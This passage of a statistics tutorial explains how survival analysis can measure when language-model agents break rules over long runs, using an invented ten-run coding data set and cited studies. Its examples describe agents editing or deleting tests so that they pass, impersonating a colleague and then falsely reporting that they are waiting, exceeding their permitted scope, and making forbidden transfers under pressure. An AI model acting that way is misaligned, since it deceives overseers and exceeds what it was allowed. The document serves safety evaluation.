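# Survival and recurrent-event analysis of language model agent logs

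## What a violation hazard is and why its shape matters

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen and how the risk of the event changes over time. Medical researchers use it to follow patients after treatment, and engineers use it to estimate how long a machine part will last. It can also be applied to language model agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line or an email account, to complete a task over many steps. The event is then the agent breaking a rule.

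Agents increasingly work for long stretches with nobody approving each step, but a safety test can cover only a limited number of steps. Whether an agent that keeps its rules for 50 steps will keep them for 500 depends on how the risk of a violation at each step changes over the run.

### Runs, steps and violations

A user might ask a coding agent to repair a program so that several failing tests pass, and forbid it to edit the tests. An agent that cannot find the bug can still get a clean result by deleting the test that fails. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes a benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Giving agents a way to abort the task lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

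A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last; papers also call it a trajectory or episode. Runs are counted in steps, and a step is normally one model turn with its tool call. The log is the record of all the steps. Suppose the coding agent lists the files at step 1, runs the tests at step 2, and then spends about thirty steps reading and attempting repairs. At step 37 it opens the test file and changes an expected value, and the tests pass. Step 37 is a violation, which is a step where the agent breaks a rule that the analysts set before they labelled the logs.

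Real logs look much like this. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating violations in agent logs, presents each run as a numbered list of messages. Each agent message contains a thought and an action, and each environment message contains the tool's output. The labeler records the number of the agent message where the violation occurs.

The step at which a violation occurs can be informative. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to get an address from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", which it had no authority to do, and messaged the wrong person. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions in all, so the violation came in roughly the first sixth of the run. A record of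 the outcome alone would show that the run failed, but not how early the violation occurred.

### The hazard and the survival function

Let T be the step of the first violation in a run. The hazard at step t is the probability of a violation at that step, given that none has happened before it:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

Suppose 1,000 runs all last at least 30 steps. In 40 of them the agent breaks the rule before step 30, and in another 12 it first breaks the rule at step 30. The hazard at step 30 is 12/960, or 1.25%, because only 960 runs reached that step without a violation. Dividing by 1,000 would instead give the probability that a new run has its first violation at step 30.

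*Survival prediction models*, an introduction to discrete-time methods, explains that the hazard is a probability when time is measured in separate units. In continuous time, it is a rate. Agents act in steps, so the discrete version is the natural one.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has had no violation up to and including step t. To get that far, a run has to pass step 1 cleanly, then step 2, and so on:

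S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With hazards of 1%, 2% and 5% at the first three steps, S(3) is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. The risk of at least one violation by step 3 is 1 − S(3), or about 8%. The formula does not require the steps to be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on no violation at earlier steps.

Even a small hazard adds up over a long run. At a steady 1% per step, a run is more likely than not to contain a violation by step 69. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound. If the hazard is at least ε on each of n occasions when the agent could break the rule, the probability of at least one violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

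That conclusion can fail if the hazard keeps shrinking. A hazard of 1/(t + 1)² is 25% at step 1, 11% at step 2 and 6% at step 3, and it leaves at least half of all runs without a violation, however long they last. Over a long run, a high initial hazard that shrinks quickly can therefore be less likely to produce a violation than a low one that persists.

### Why a violation rate hides the timing

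Most evaluations report a violation rate. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of how researchers build and test agents, defines it in the usual way, as the average of one violation score per run. A violation at step 3 then counts the same as one at step 97. If every run lasts 100 steps and each score is yes or no, the rate estimates 1 − S(100), the probability of a violation by step 100. Many different hazards give the same probability.

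Dividing by the number of steps does not solve the problem, because the resulting average hazard describes each step only if the hazard is constant.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. The researchers then told the agents to finish the task and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early, and the rate rose to 43.6%.

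But the median number of tool calls per run also rose, from 22 to 41. The pressure may have made each call riskier, or the agents may have made nearly twice as many calls at the same risk per call. By a crude calculation that treats all models and tasks alike, the extra calls alone would raise a 32% rate to roughly 50%, more than enough to account for the rise.

Even a little information about timing helps narrow down what causes violations. Lee and colleagues looked at 439 matched pairs of runs in which the agent broke the rule only under pressure. In half of the pairs, the violation came before the first reminder, so the reminders explain at most half of the increase in violations.

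Published results rarely include enough information to estimate how the chance of a violation builds up from attempt to attempt, alongside the competing chances of finishing or stopping. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that none reported everything needed.

### Two agents with the same violation rate

Suppose a developer tests two agents on runs of exactly 100 steps, and each breaks the rule in 10% of them.

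Agent A has a flat hazard, meaning it stays the same throughout the run. Solving (1 − h)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9 gives h ≈ 0.00105, or about one in 950 at every step.

Agent B has a rising hazard, here proportional to the step number t, so h(t) = ct. The survival function reaches 0.9 at step 100 if c is about 0.0000208. The hazard is then one in 48,000 at step 1 and one in 480 at step 100, and it exceeds Agent A's from around step 50.

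| Length of run | Agent A, flat hazard | Agent B, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 100 steps | 10% | 10% |
| 200 steps | 19% | 34% |
| 400 steps | 34% | 81% |

When hazards are small, the risk depends almost entirely on their sum. Agent A's sum grows in proportion to run length and Agent B's grows with the square of run length, so doubling the run doubles A's sum and quadruples B's. This is why B's risk at 200 steps is about the same as A's at 400.

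A developer who tested both agents for only 50 steps would conclude that B is twice as safe as A, but A is safer for any job longer than 100 steps.

### Flat or rising

The methods have to tell two hypotheses apart: either each step carries the same risk, or the risk grows as the run goes on.

If the hazard is flat, a test result is enough to calculate the survival probability of a longer run. Doubling the length squares the probability, so 0.9 becomes 0.81. The risk doesn't depend on how long the agent has already run without a violation, so a run that has reached step 100 without one faces the same 10% risk over the next 100 steps as a new run does over its first 100. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a reason to expect this pattern for a related event, failing at the task. A long task may be a chain of subtasks, each with its own chance of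 going wrong, and a longer task has more of them.

If the hazard is rising, extrapolating from a short test understates the risk of a longer run, and the error grows with the length of that run. If Agent B reaches step 100 without a violation, it has a 27% chance of one in the next 100 steps. Splitting a 200-step run into two fresh runs of 100 steps would lower B's total risk from 34% to 19%, and four runs of 50 steps would lower it to about 10%. Agent A's total risk is 19% however the developer divides the work. The gain for B depends on a fresh start resetting the hazard, which may not happen if the cause lies in the task (such as a bug that the agent still cannot fix) rather than in the agent's long history.

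There is good reason to suspect that the hazard rises in some settings, because a rule given at the start of a run is followed by more and more text as the run continues. Shen and colleagues tested this with rules such as asking for approval before deleting any email. With a short history, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of cases, whether or not the current request restated the rule. With a long history, it did so in 12.4% of cases when the rule was not restated and 1.0% when it was. The study compared separate tasks with short and long histories, so it supports a mechanism for a rising hazard but doesn't measure the hazard over a run.

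*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In it, agents moved files while the locks on some files changed during the run. Agents that did not reason before acting moved locked files increasingly often as the run went on, while agents that reasoned did so at a low rate throughout. This rate is per eligible attempt and includes repeat violations, so it is similar to the hazard but not identical.

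In *BABA-Bench* (2026), by contrast, where agents act on behalf of patients, the first permission violation came at a median of 42% of the way through runs that achieved all their required outcomes. In 35% of these runs, it came in the first third. A flat, low hazard would spread first violations evenly, with a median near 50% and a third of them in the first third. A low hazard proportional to the step number would put the median at 71% and only one in nine in the first third. The reported figures are far closer to the flat case, but they are weak evidence at best because they pool different models and tasks and measure position as a share of each run.

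A hazard can also fall. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a task modelled on the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. Agents took the small reward in 17.6% of runs, and about a third of those failures came at the first step. The pattern differed among the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had a second period of risk late in the run. Taking the reward early is not quite breaking a rule, but these differences give reason not to assume any one shape for agents in general.

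### Where the methods come from

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, traces the mathematics of hazards to nineteenth-century insurance companies that needed to set profitable rates for insuring lives and ships. Engineers later applied it to manufactured parts and found that, for many products, the hazard falls when they are new, stays flat for a long time, and rises as they wear out.

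Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) introduced the standard method for estimating a survival curve. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Meier was studying cancer at the time and Kaplan the lifetimes of vacuum tubes. In both fields, observation of some patients or tubes ended before the event happened, as it does for some runs in agent logs. In 1972 David Cox presented a regression model that relates the hazard to measured characteristics of each individual. De Stavola (2013) recounts the history of Cox's paper.

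Researchers began applying survival analysis to language models in about 2025. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) treats the number of responses drawn from a model before an unsafe one appears as a survival time. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies Cox's model and others to 36,951 turns of adversarial conversation with nine models. Ord's half-life proposal appeared the same year, and researchers have disputed the shape of the hazard since. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the hazard of task failure declines as a task goes on. They based this on curves that plot success against the length of different tasks. Zhao (2026) then proved, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that these curves are compatible with a flat, falling or rising hazard within each task. Logs also record the step at which each violation happened, but differences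 between tasks can still distort the hazard computed from them.

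## Turning transcripts into event data

A survival analysis requires knowing how many steps each run went without a violation and what ended that count. To get this from a transcript, analysts have to decide what a violation is, what a step is and which steps to count. These decisions can change the shape of the hazard, so analysts should make them before looking at the logs. Otherwise they can easily settle on whichever definition gives the most striking curve.

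### What counts as breaking the rule

A rule such as "do not edit the tests" may be clear enough for an agent but not for a labeller. The labelling guide has to settle in advance whether, for example, an agent breaks the rule by adding a new test or by changing a setting so that the test runner skips a file.

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) wrote guides of this sort for 30 security-testing tasks in which an agent could reach its goal only by going beyond its permitted scope. In one task, the agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary user and checks whether it can read a restricted ticket. Its instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket. Requesting the ticket directly is allowed because the client asked for that test, but reassigning the ticket to the agent's own account is a violation.

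A script can detect some violations, such as a write to a forbidden folder. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), scripts check the cases that can be decided from the tool arguments or the state of the environment, and a language model judge handles those that need interpretation. The judge is blinded to each run's experimental condition.

The guide also has to specify which step gets the label. Suppose the coding agent decides at step 30, without evidence, that the tests are wrong, and edits one at step 37. *OpenClawBench* (2026) has labellers mark the earliest step at which intervening could plausibly have prevented the later trouble, which is step 30. *DreamGuard* (2026) has them mark the earliest action that by itself crosses the safety boundary, which is step 37. Step 37 is the natural choice for a rule violation, because the agent had broken no rule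 before then.

Definitions of when a failure happens can differ by several steps. Wang and colleagues had a language model mark where the fault began in 88 failed runs, then compared its answers with the steps human labellers had called decisive. The model placed the start of the fault before the decisive step in 37 runs, by a median of 3 steps.

Sometimes a log shows that a violation happened but not when. *DreamGuard* keeps such runs in its overall results but excludes them from its timing measures. In a survival analysis, excluding them makes the agent look safer than it is, because every run removed contains a violation. The alternative is to record the range of steps in which the violation must have occurred, which statisticians call interval censoring.

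### Attempted and effected violations

Studies differ on whether a coding agent breaks a rule against editing test files if it tries to edit one and the system refuses. Caldwell and colleagues count any tool call that crosses the boundary, even if it returns an error, but not private reasoning about crossing it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* counts only actions that the system carried out.

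Attempts are the better measure of how the agent behaves. Effects are closer to the harm done, but they also depend on how well the environment is defended. Bouke writes the relationship as

e(t) = a(t) × b(t)

where a(t) is the probability that the agent makes a forbidden attempt at step t, given that the run is still going, b(t) is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and e(t) is the hazard of an effected violation.

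Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of attempting a forbidden action at each step, but the share of attempts that succeed rises from 10% to 50% as it finds unguarded routes. The per-step hazard of a successful violation then rises from 0.2% to 1%. An analyst who saw only the successful violations might conclude that the agent was becoming less careful.

The choice to count attempts or only effects as violations also determines how long a run stays in the risk set, which is the group of runs still under way and free of violations just before a given step. A run leaves the risk set at its first blocked edit if attempts count, but stays in it if only effects count.

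Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured both attempted and completed violations by agents that made bank transfers under a limit of $1,000. In scenarios that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time when the system blocked them. When the system allowed them, the model completed forbidden transfers 41% of the time. These figures come from separate sets of runs, and nothing blocked the transfers in the second set, so they don't show that half of all attempts succeed. If a log records each attempt with its result, analysts can calculate the hazards of attempt and completion from the same runs.

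### The clock

Some agents make more than one tool call in a step. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of logs from agents developing research ideas, messages with tool calls contained 3.27 of them on average and at most 13.

The choice of clock matters because a hazard can be flat on one clock and rising on another. Suppose every tool call carries a 1% risk, and the agent makes one call per turn early in the run and batches of four later. The hazard per call stays at 1%, but the hazard per turn rises from 1% to 3.9%.

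More generally, suppose each unit of some other clock carries a small constant risk λ, and step t takes up n(t) of those units. Then

h(t) ≈ λ × n(t)

so the hazard per step rises and falls with the number of units per step. The same applies to tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) if an agent writes longer messages as the run continues. Minutes can push the other way. If the agent's test suite takes longer and longer to finish, a hazard that is flat per step will fall per minute.

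The right unit of time depends on the question. A developer deciding how many turns to allow needs the hazard per turn. Someone comparing two models may prefer to count tool calls, because one model may make more of them per turn. If the hazard rises whether time is counted in turns or tool calls, batching several calls into a turn cannot alone explain the rise.

### Steps with no chance to break the rule

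Some steps give the agent no opportunity to violate a rule. In the "Alex Turner" run from Wang and colleagues, the agent changed something outside itself only twice, when it renamed the account and when it messaged the wrong person. For a rule about external changes, most of the run's 98 steps arguably don't count as exposure.

In the helpdesk task, the exposure count depends on when exposure begins. In a run without restrictions, the agent learned at step 3 that the system had a function for reassigning tickets. It tried ordinary requests at steps 8 and 12, then reassigned the ticket at step 22. If the rule had applied, this would have been a violation after 22 steps of exposure, or 19 if exposure began only once the agent knew of the function.

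A hazard computed over every step combines how often an opportunity arises with how often the agent takes it. Suppose an agent takes 5% of its opportunities throughout a run. If opportunities arise at 10% of steps in the first half and 40% in the second, the hazard per step rises from 0.5% to 2%, while the hazard per opportunity stays at 5%.

Developers need the hazard per step to predict the risk of a longer run of the same kind. The hazard per opportunity, which is close to what *Computation, Not Memory* measured with its locked files, better shows whether the agent's behaviour changes. But agents partly create their own opportunities. A coding agent that searches the test folder has already done something relevant, and an analysis that starts counting only afterwards will miss it. The safest approach is to keep every step in the data and mark those that offered an opportunity.

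### How each run ends

A run can stop being at risk of a first violation because the agent breaks the rule, finishes the task, stops to ask for help, or reaches its step limit. A monitor may also shut the run down, or the software may crash. Each type of ending needs its own code, because each provides different information about what would have happened next.

The last line of a log does not always show how the run ended. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so a labeller who read only the ending would code the run as finished.

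The analysis also needs a rule for handling malformed output. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) excluded malformed replies using criteria set beforehand. In the related marshmallow study by Bogdanov and colleagues, only 15 of the 84,540 runs were invalid, so the rule hardly mattered there. It could matter more for an agent whose output deteriorates late in long runs, because most of the excluded steps would then be late ones.

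### Censoring

A run is censored when observation ends before any violation, so the analyst has only a lower bound on the violation time. For example, if a run reaches its limit of 100 steps without a violation, the violation time is greater than 100, but the agent might have broken the rule at step 101 or never.

A censored run is still useful, because it includes 100 steps at which a violation could have happened and didn't. Leaving it out would make the agent look more dangerous than it is. Recording a violation at step 100 would be worse, because it would add an event that never happened.

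Standard methods assume that censoring is independent of the risk. If C is the step at which observation ends, the requirement is that

Pr(T = t | T ≥ t, C ≥ t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

The runs still under observation at step t must have the same hazard as all the runs that would have reached step t without a violation if no run had been cut short.

A step budget fixed in advance meets this condition because it stops every run at the same step, whatever the agent has been doing. But a budget only meets it when the analysis measures time in the same unit. If the limit is in minutes or tokens and the analysis counts steps, slow or wordy runs are cut off at earlier steps, and those may well be the runs in which the agent is struggling.

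Whether the agent knows its budget also matters. An agent that knows it has five steps left may behave differently from one that expects to continue, so the hazard may not carry over to a longer run. Bouke points out that this doesn't bias the estimates for runs with the same budget.

A monitor that stops suspicious runs breaks the condition. Suppose 100 runs reach step 50 without a violation. In 20 of them the agent is stuck, and the chance of a violation in the next ten steps is 50%. In the other 80 it is 5%. Without a monitor, 14 runs would have a violation on average. Now suppose a monitor stops 15 of the stuck runs at step 50. Of the 85 that continue, 6.5 would have a violation on average, or 7.6%. An analyst who treated the stopped runs as ordinary censoring would report the agent's risk without a monitor as 7.6% instead of 14%.

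An agent that quits when stuck causes the same problem even without a monitor, since being stuck is often what leads it to cheat. The bias can also run in the opposite direction if the most careful agents give up soonest, because the runs that remain are then riskier than average.

A monitor that only watches does no such damage, because it does not change which runs remain.

### Why finishing is not censoring

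Finishing the task and stopping to ask for help are competing events because each ends the run, so no violation can follow. If a run finishes the task at step 40 without a recorded violation, treating it as censored at 40 would wrongly imply that a violation occurs at some unknown later step.

The coding doesn't affect the hazard, because under either choice the run counts as exposure up to its last step and then leaves the risk set. It matters when the analyst uses hazards to calculate the probability that a run contains a violation.

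Suppose a run has a budget of ten steps, and at each step it has a 10% chance of a violation and a 10% chance of finishing cleanly. Bouke calculates that 45% of runs will contain a violation. An analyst who treated the finished runs as censored and used only the violation hazard would get 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which would be the risk if the agent never finished its work. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which the next section explains, handles competing endings correctly.

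How to code a stopped run can depend on the question. If a developer will always use the monitor, being stopped by it is a competing ending, and the monitored runs show the risk of a violation directly. In the example above, 6.5 in 100 runs have a violation between steps 50 and 60 with the monitor in place. If the question is how the agent would behave without the monitor, the stopped runs are censored, and the censoring is not independent of the risk.

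Treating different endings of a run as the same outcome can hide why a safety measure works. On ImpossibleBench, agents that could abort the task cheated far less often. They may have been less inclined to cheat at each step, or they may have aborted before they would have cheated. According to Bouke, the benchmark did not record aborting as a separate outcome, so we cannot tell these explanations apart from its published rates.

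### Ten runs as a data set

The remaining sections use a small invented data set. A developer gives a coding agent ten attempts, called runs, at repairing programs and forbids it to change the test files. A violation is any tool call that tries to change a test file, whether or not it succeeds. A step is one model turn with one tool call, and every step counts as exposure. Each run has a budget of 100 steps.

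| Run | Last step at risk | Ending | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Violation | 1 |
| 2 | 35 | Violation | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | Finished cleanly | 2 |
| 4 | 55 | Violation | 1 |
| 5 | 60 | Finished cleanly | 2 |
| 6 | 75 | Violation | 1 |
| 7 | 90 | Violation | 1 |
| 8 | 100 | Budget reached | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | Budget reached | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | Budget reached | 0 |

Code 1 marks a violation, code 2 a competing ending, and code 0 censoring. Runs 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 may have continued after their first violation, but those later steps do not count here because each run can have only one first violation.

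The ten runs contain 5 violations in 665 steps of exposure, an average of 0.75% per step. Dividing by the 1,000 steps the budget allowed would give 0.5%, which is too low because the runs were not at risk for 335 of those steps. The risk set shrinks as runs drop out, from all ten at step 10 to seven at step 55 and four at step 90.

The same data can have one row for each step:

| Run | Step | Violation | Clean finish |
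|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 3 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The full table has 665 rows. The violation column contains five 1s, and the clean-finish column contains two. Runs 8, 9 and 10 are censored, so they have only zeros. The longer table adds no information about timing, but it can record things that change during a run, such as context length or the number of failed tool calls. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted their hazard model to data in this form, with one row for every agent at every step.

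### What published evaluations record

Most published evaluations do not release enough to build either table. Bouke's audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations gives the details:

| Field | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step logs released in full | 20 |
| Step-by-step logs released in part | 6 |
| Running out of budget merged with failure | 79 |
| Stopping safely recorded as an outcome of its own | 26 |
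| Blocked attempts scored separately from successful ones | 11 |
| No statement of whether the agent knows its budget | 90 |

Merging budget exhaustion with failure is especially damaging because readers cannot then work out the risk set from the published results. A run that used all its steps was still at risk when observation ended, but a run in which the agent gave up had already left the risk set.

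The evaluations also used 17 units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. Comparing a hazard of 1% per call with one of 1% per minute requires knowing how many calls the agent makes in a minute.

Prospects are better for estimating only the hazard of a violation. Of the 26 evaluations that released at least some step-by-step logs, Bouke judged that 11 would allow this, in some cases after relabelling. A study of reasoning effort with 840 runs came closest to a complete record. It fixed the unit and the budgets, distinguished running out of budget from failure, and recorded blocked attempts, but it had no code for an agent that chose to stop.

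When a second reader coded a sample of 30 evaluations from the audit, the two readers agreed on the attempt unit in only half of them. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations, including all 26 with step-by-step logs. None recorded every field that his full model needs, even with every doubtful answer resolved in the evaluations' favour.

### How accurately judges find the step

Reading thousands of long logs by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often use a language model to judge them. These judges are much better at noticing that something went wrong than at finding where. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 runs with about nine agent steps each. The best judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs. Judges also tended to label bad steps as correct. In *HINTBench*, where runs average 24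 steps, the best model in the main comparison scored about 59 out of 100 for locating risky steps, against 90 for humans, even though answers within three steps counted as matches. When judges also had to name the exact type of risk, the best score was 37, against 73 for humans.

Judges find it even harder to locate mistakes in longer runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on software and terminal tasks averaging about 30 steps. The judges found the exact first mistake in 7% to 32% of failed runs and missed it by 7 to 14 steps on average. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. Most of these tests concern mistakes in general, which are harder to define than a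 breach of a specific rule, and newer judges may do better. Still, where a script can detect the breach, such as a change to the test files, it is preferable to a judge.

Labelling errors change event times in predictable ways. If a judge places Run 2's violation at step 42 instead of step 35, the data include seven extra steps of violation-free exposure. By contrast, a false alarm ends a run's exposure too soon. Such errors also increase the number of runs needed to tell a flat hazard from a rising one.

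A missed violation can distort the estimated hazard more than a late label. Suppose the judge misses Run 1's violation at step 10, then catches the agent editing another test file at step 70 and records that as the first violation. The data still contain five first violations, now over 725 steps, so the average hazard falls only slightly, from 0.75% to 0.69%. But the first violations are recorded at steps 35, 55, 70, 75 and 90, so the hazard appears to be zero for the first third of the budget and to rise after that.

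## Estimating the survival curve and the per-step hazard

The simplest survival curve is the share of runs still free of violations at each step. This works for the ten coding runs until step 40, when Run 3 ends without a violation. Nobody knows what the agent would have done by step 55 if that run had continued, so counting it as a survivor there would be a guess, as would leaving the run out altogether.

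### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Kaplan and Meier avoided the guess by estimating the hazard at each step from the runs still at risk, then multiplying the chances of getting through each step. If r(t) runs are in the risk set at step t and d(t) of them have their first violation there, the estimates are

ĥ(t) = d(t) / r(t)

Ŝ(t) = (1 − ĥ(1)) × (1 − ĥ(2)) × … × (1 − ĥ(t))

The fraction d/r is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the per-step hazard. For a candidate hazard h, the probability of d violations among r runs is proportional to hᵈ(1 − h)ʳ⁻ᵈ, which is largest at h = d/r. Kaplan and Meier proved that no survival curve of any shape makes the observed data more probable than the one built from these estimates.

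A step without a violation has an estimated hazard of zero and multiplies the curve by 1. The ten runs therefore need only five multiplications:

| Step | Runs at risk | Violations | Factor | Ŝ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 35 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.800 |
| 55 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.686 |
| 75 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.549 |
| 90 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.411 |

The clean finishes at steps 40 and 60 do not lower the curve, but they shrink the risk set, so each later violation lowers the curve by a larger fraction of its current value. If one run ends cleanly at the same step as another run's violation, the convention is to count both as at risk for that step.

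The method can also combine tests of different lengths. In Kaplan and Meier's example, engineers test 100 items for two years; 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. They test another 1,000 items for one year only, and 750 fail. In total, 280 of 1,100 items survive the first year, or 25.5%. Of the 30 items tested for a second year, half survive it, so the two-year estimate is 0.255 × 0.5, or about 13%. In the same way, a developer could combine a few runs of 200 steps with many runs of 100, if the tasks are of the same kind and the developer fixed the step budgets in advance.

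### How much the curve can be trusted

The usual standard error comes from Greenwood's formula, which adds up a term for each step with a violation:

Var[Ŝ(t)] ≈ Ŝ(t)² × Σ d / (r(r − d))

For the ten runs, the sum up to step 100 is 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/42 + 1/20 + 1/12, or 0.182. Its square root is 0.427, and multiplying by 0.411 gives a standard error of 0.176.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.76. But the same recipe at step 10 gives an upper limit of 1.09, which is impossible for a probability. As SAS explains in the documentation for its statistics software, the remedy is to calculate the interval on a scale that has no upper or lower limit, then convert it back. A common choice is the log-log scale, ln(−ln S), which gives the limits

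Ŝ(t) raised to the power exp(±1.96 × 0.427 / ln Ŝ(t))

At step 100 the powers are 2.56 and 0.39, which give an interval of 0.10 to 0.71. The ten runs are consistent with the agent getting through 100 steps without a violation anywhere from about one time in ten to seven times in ten.

The right-hand end of the curve is the least certain because it depends on the fewest runs. The violations at steps 75 and 90, with five and four runs at risk, contribute 73% of Greenwood's sum. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends, as a rule of thumb, ending the plot where fewer than five patients remain at risk and printing the number at risk under the curve. By that rule, the coding agent's curve would stop at step 75. Past step 100, the data show only that the survival probability lies between 0 and 0.411.

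### How many runs will contain a violation

Five of the ten runs (50%) contained a violation. Using Ŝ(100) = 0.411 to calculate that share gives 59%, which is nine points too high because the estimate treats the two clean finishes as censoring.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator avoids this by keeping track of all the ways a run can end. Let U(t) be the estimated probability that a run is still under way and free of violations after step t. It falls at violations and at clean finishes alike. The estimated probability of a violation by step t, known as the cumulative incidence, is

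F̂(t) = Σ U(s − 1) × d(s) / r(s), summed over steps s up to t

At step 55, for instance, 70% of runs are still under way and one of the seven breaks the rule, so Aalen–Johansen adds 0.7 × 1/7, or 10 percentage points. Kaplan–Meier adds 11.4 points because it starts from 80%, since the run that had finished did not lower its curve. At steps 75 and 90, Kaplan–Meier adds 13.7 points each time and Aalen–Johansen adds 10.

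| Step | Ending | U just before | Cumulative incidence of violation | 1 − Ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Violation | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 35 | Violation | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | Clean finish | 0.8 | 20% | 20% |
| 55 | Violation | 0.7 | 30% | 31% |
| 60 | Clean finish | 0.6 | 30% | 31% |
| 75 | Violation | 0.5 | 40% | 45% |
| 90 | Violation | 0.4 | 50% | 59% |

Here the Aalen–Johansen estimate is just five runs out of ten, because no run was censored before step 100. The estimator is needed when budgets differ and some runs stop early.

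The 50% is the estimated share of runs of this kind, with this budget, that will contain a violation. The 59% is the estimated share that would contain one if no run could finish early, and if the runs that did finish would otherwise have faced the same hazard as the rest. The second condition is a strong assumption, because an agent whose tests already pass no longer has a reason to edit them. A developer who wants to know how often to expect a violation should use the 50%. The remaining 50% consists of the 20% of all runs that finished and the 30% that reached the budget, so it is not the share of runs still going.

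The gap can matter in large data sets too. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) estimated the five-year risk of cardiovascular death among patients admitted to hospital with heart failure, some of whom died of other causes. The estimate was 43.0% by the Kaplan–Meier method and 36.8% by cumulative incidence. The overestimate arises even when the two kinds of death are independent. It also makes the separate risks add up to more than the combined risk. For the coding agent, the Kaplan–Meier method gives 59% for violations and 27% for clean finishes, a total of 86%, although only 70% of runs ended either way.

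The size of the error depends on when runs finish as well as how many do. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) compares two invented groups of 100 patients, each with 30 relapses and 40 deaths without relapse. When all the deaths came first, the Kaplan–Meier method gave a 50% risk of relapse. When all the relapses came first, it gave the correct 30%. In the coding data, if both clean finishes had come after step 90, both methods would give 50%. If both had come before step 10, the Kaplan–Meier figure would be 62.5%.

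This makes fixed thresholds risky. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when more than 10% of patients have a competing event, or when competing events are at least as common as the event of interest. Agents that finish most tasks will usually exceed both thresholds, but both curves are easy to calculate, so there is little reason to rely on a threshold.

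Competing endings also cap the risk of a violation. If the hazards of violation and clean finish are both flat, Bouke shows that the cumulative incidence of violation levels off at the violation hazard divided by the sum of the two. On average, the coding agent's runs end in a violation 5 times and in a clean finish 2 times per 665 steps, so even with an unlimited budget, 71% of runs would contain a violation rather than all of them. Under the same assumption, the longest budget that keeps the risk at or below 10% is 14 steps. Both numbers depend on the hazards being flat, which has not yet been shown from the data.

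### Seeing the shape of the hazard

A survival curve can only fall or stay level, so a falling curve doesn't show that the hazard is rising. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, the curve drops from 100% to 61% over the first 50 steps, then to 37% over the next 50. The second drop is smaller because fewer runs are still free of violations. If the curve fell by the same amount over both 50-step stretches, the hazard would be rising.

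It is easier to judge the shape from the cumulative hazard, which the Nelson–Aalen estimator builds by adding the estimated hazards instead of multiplying survival chances:

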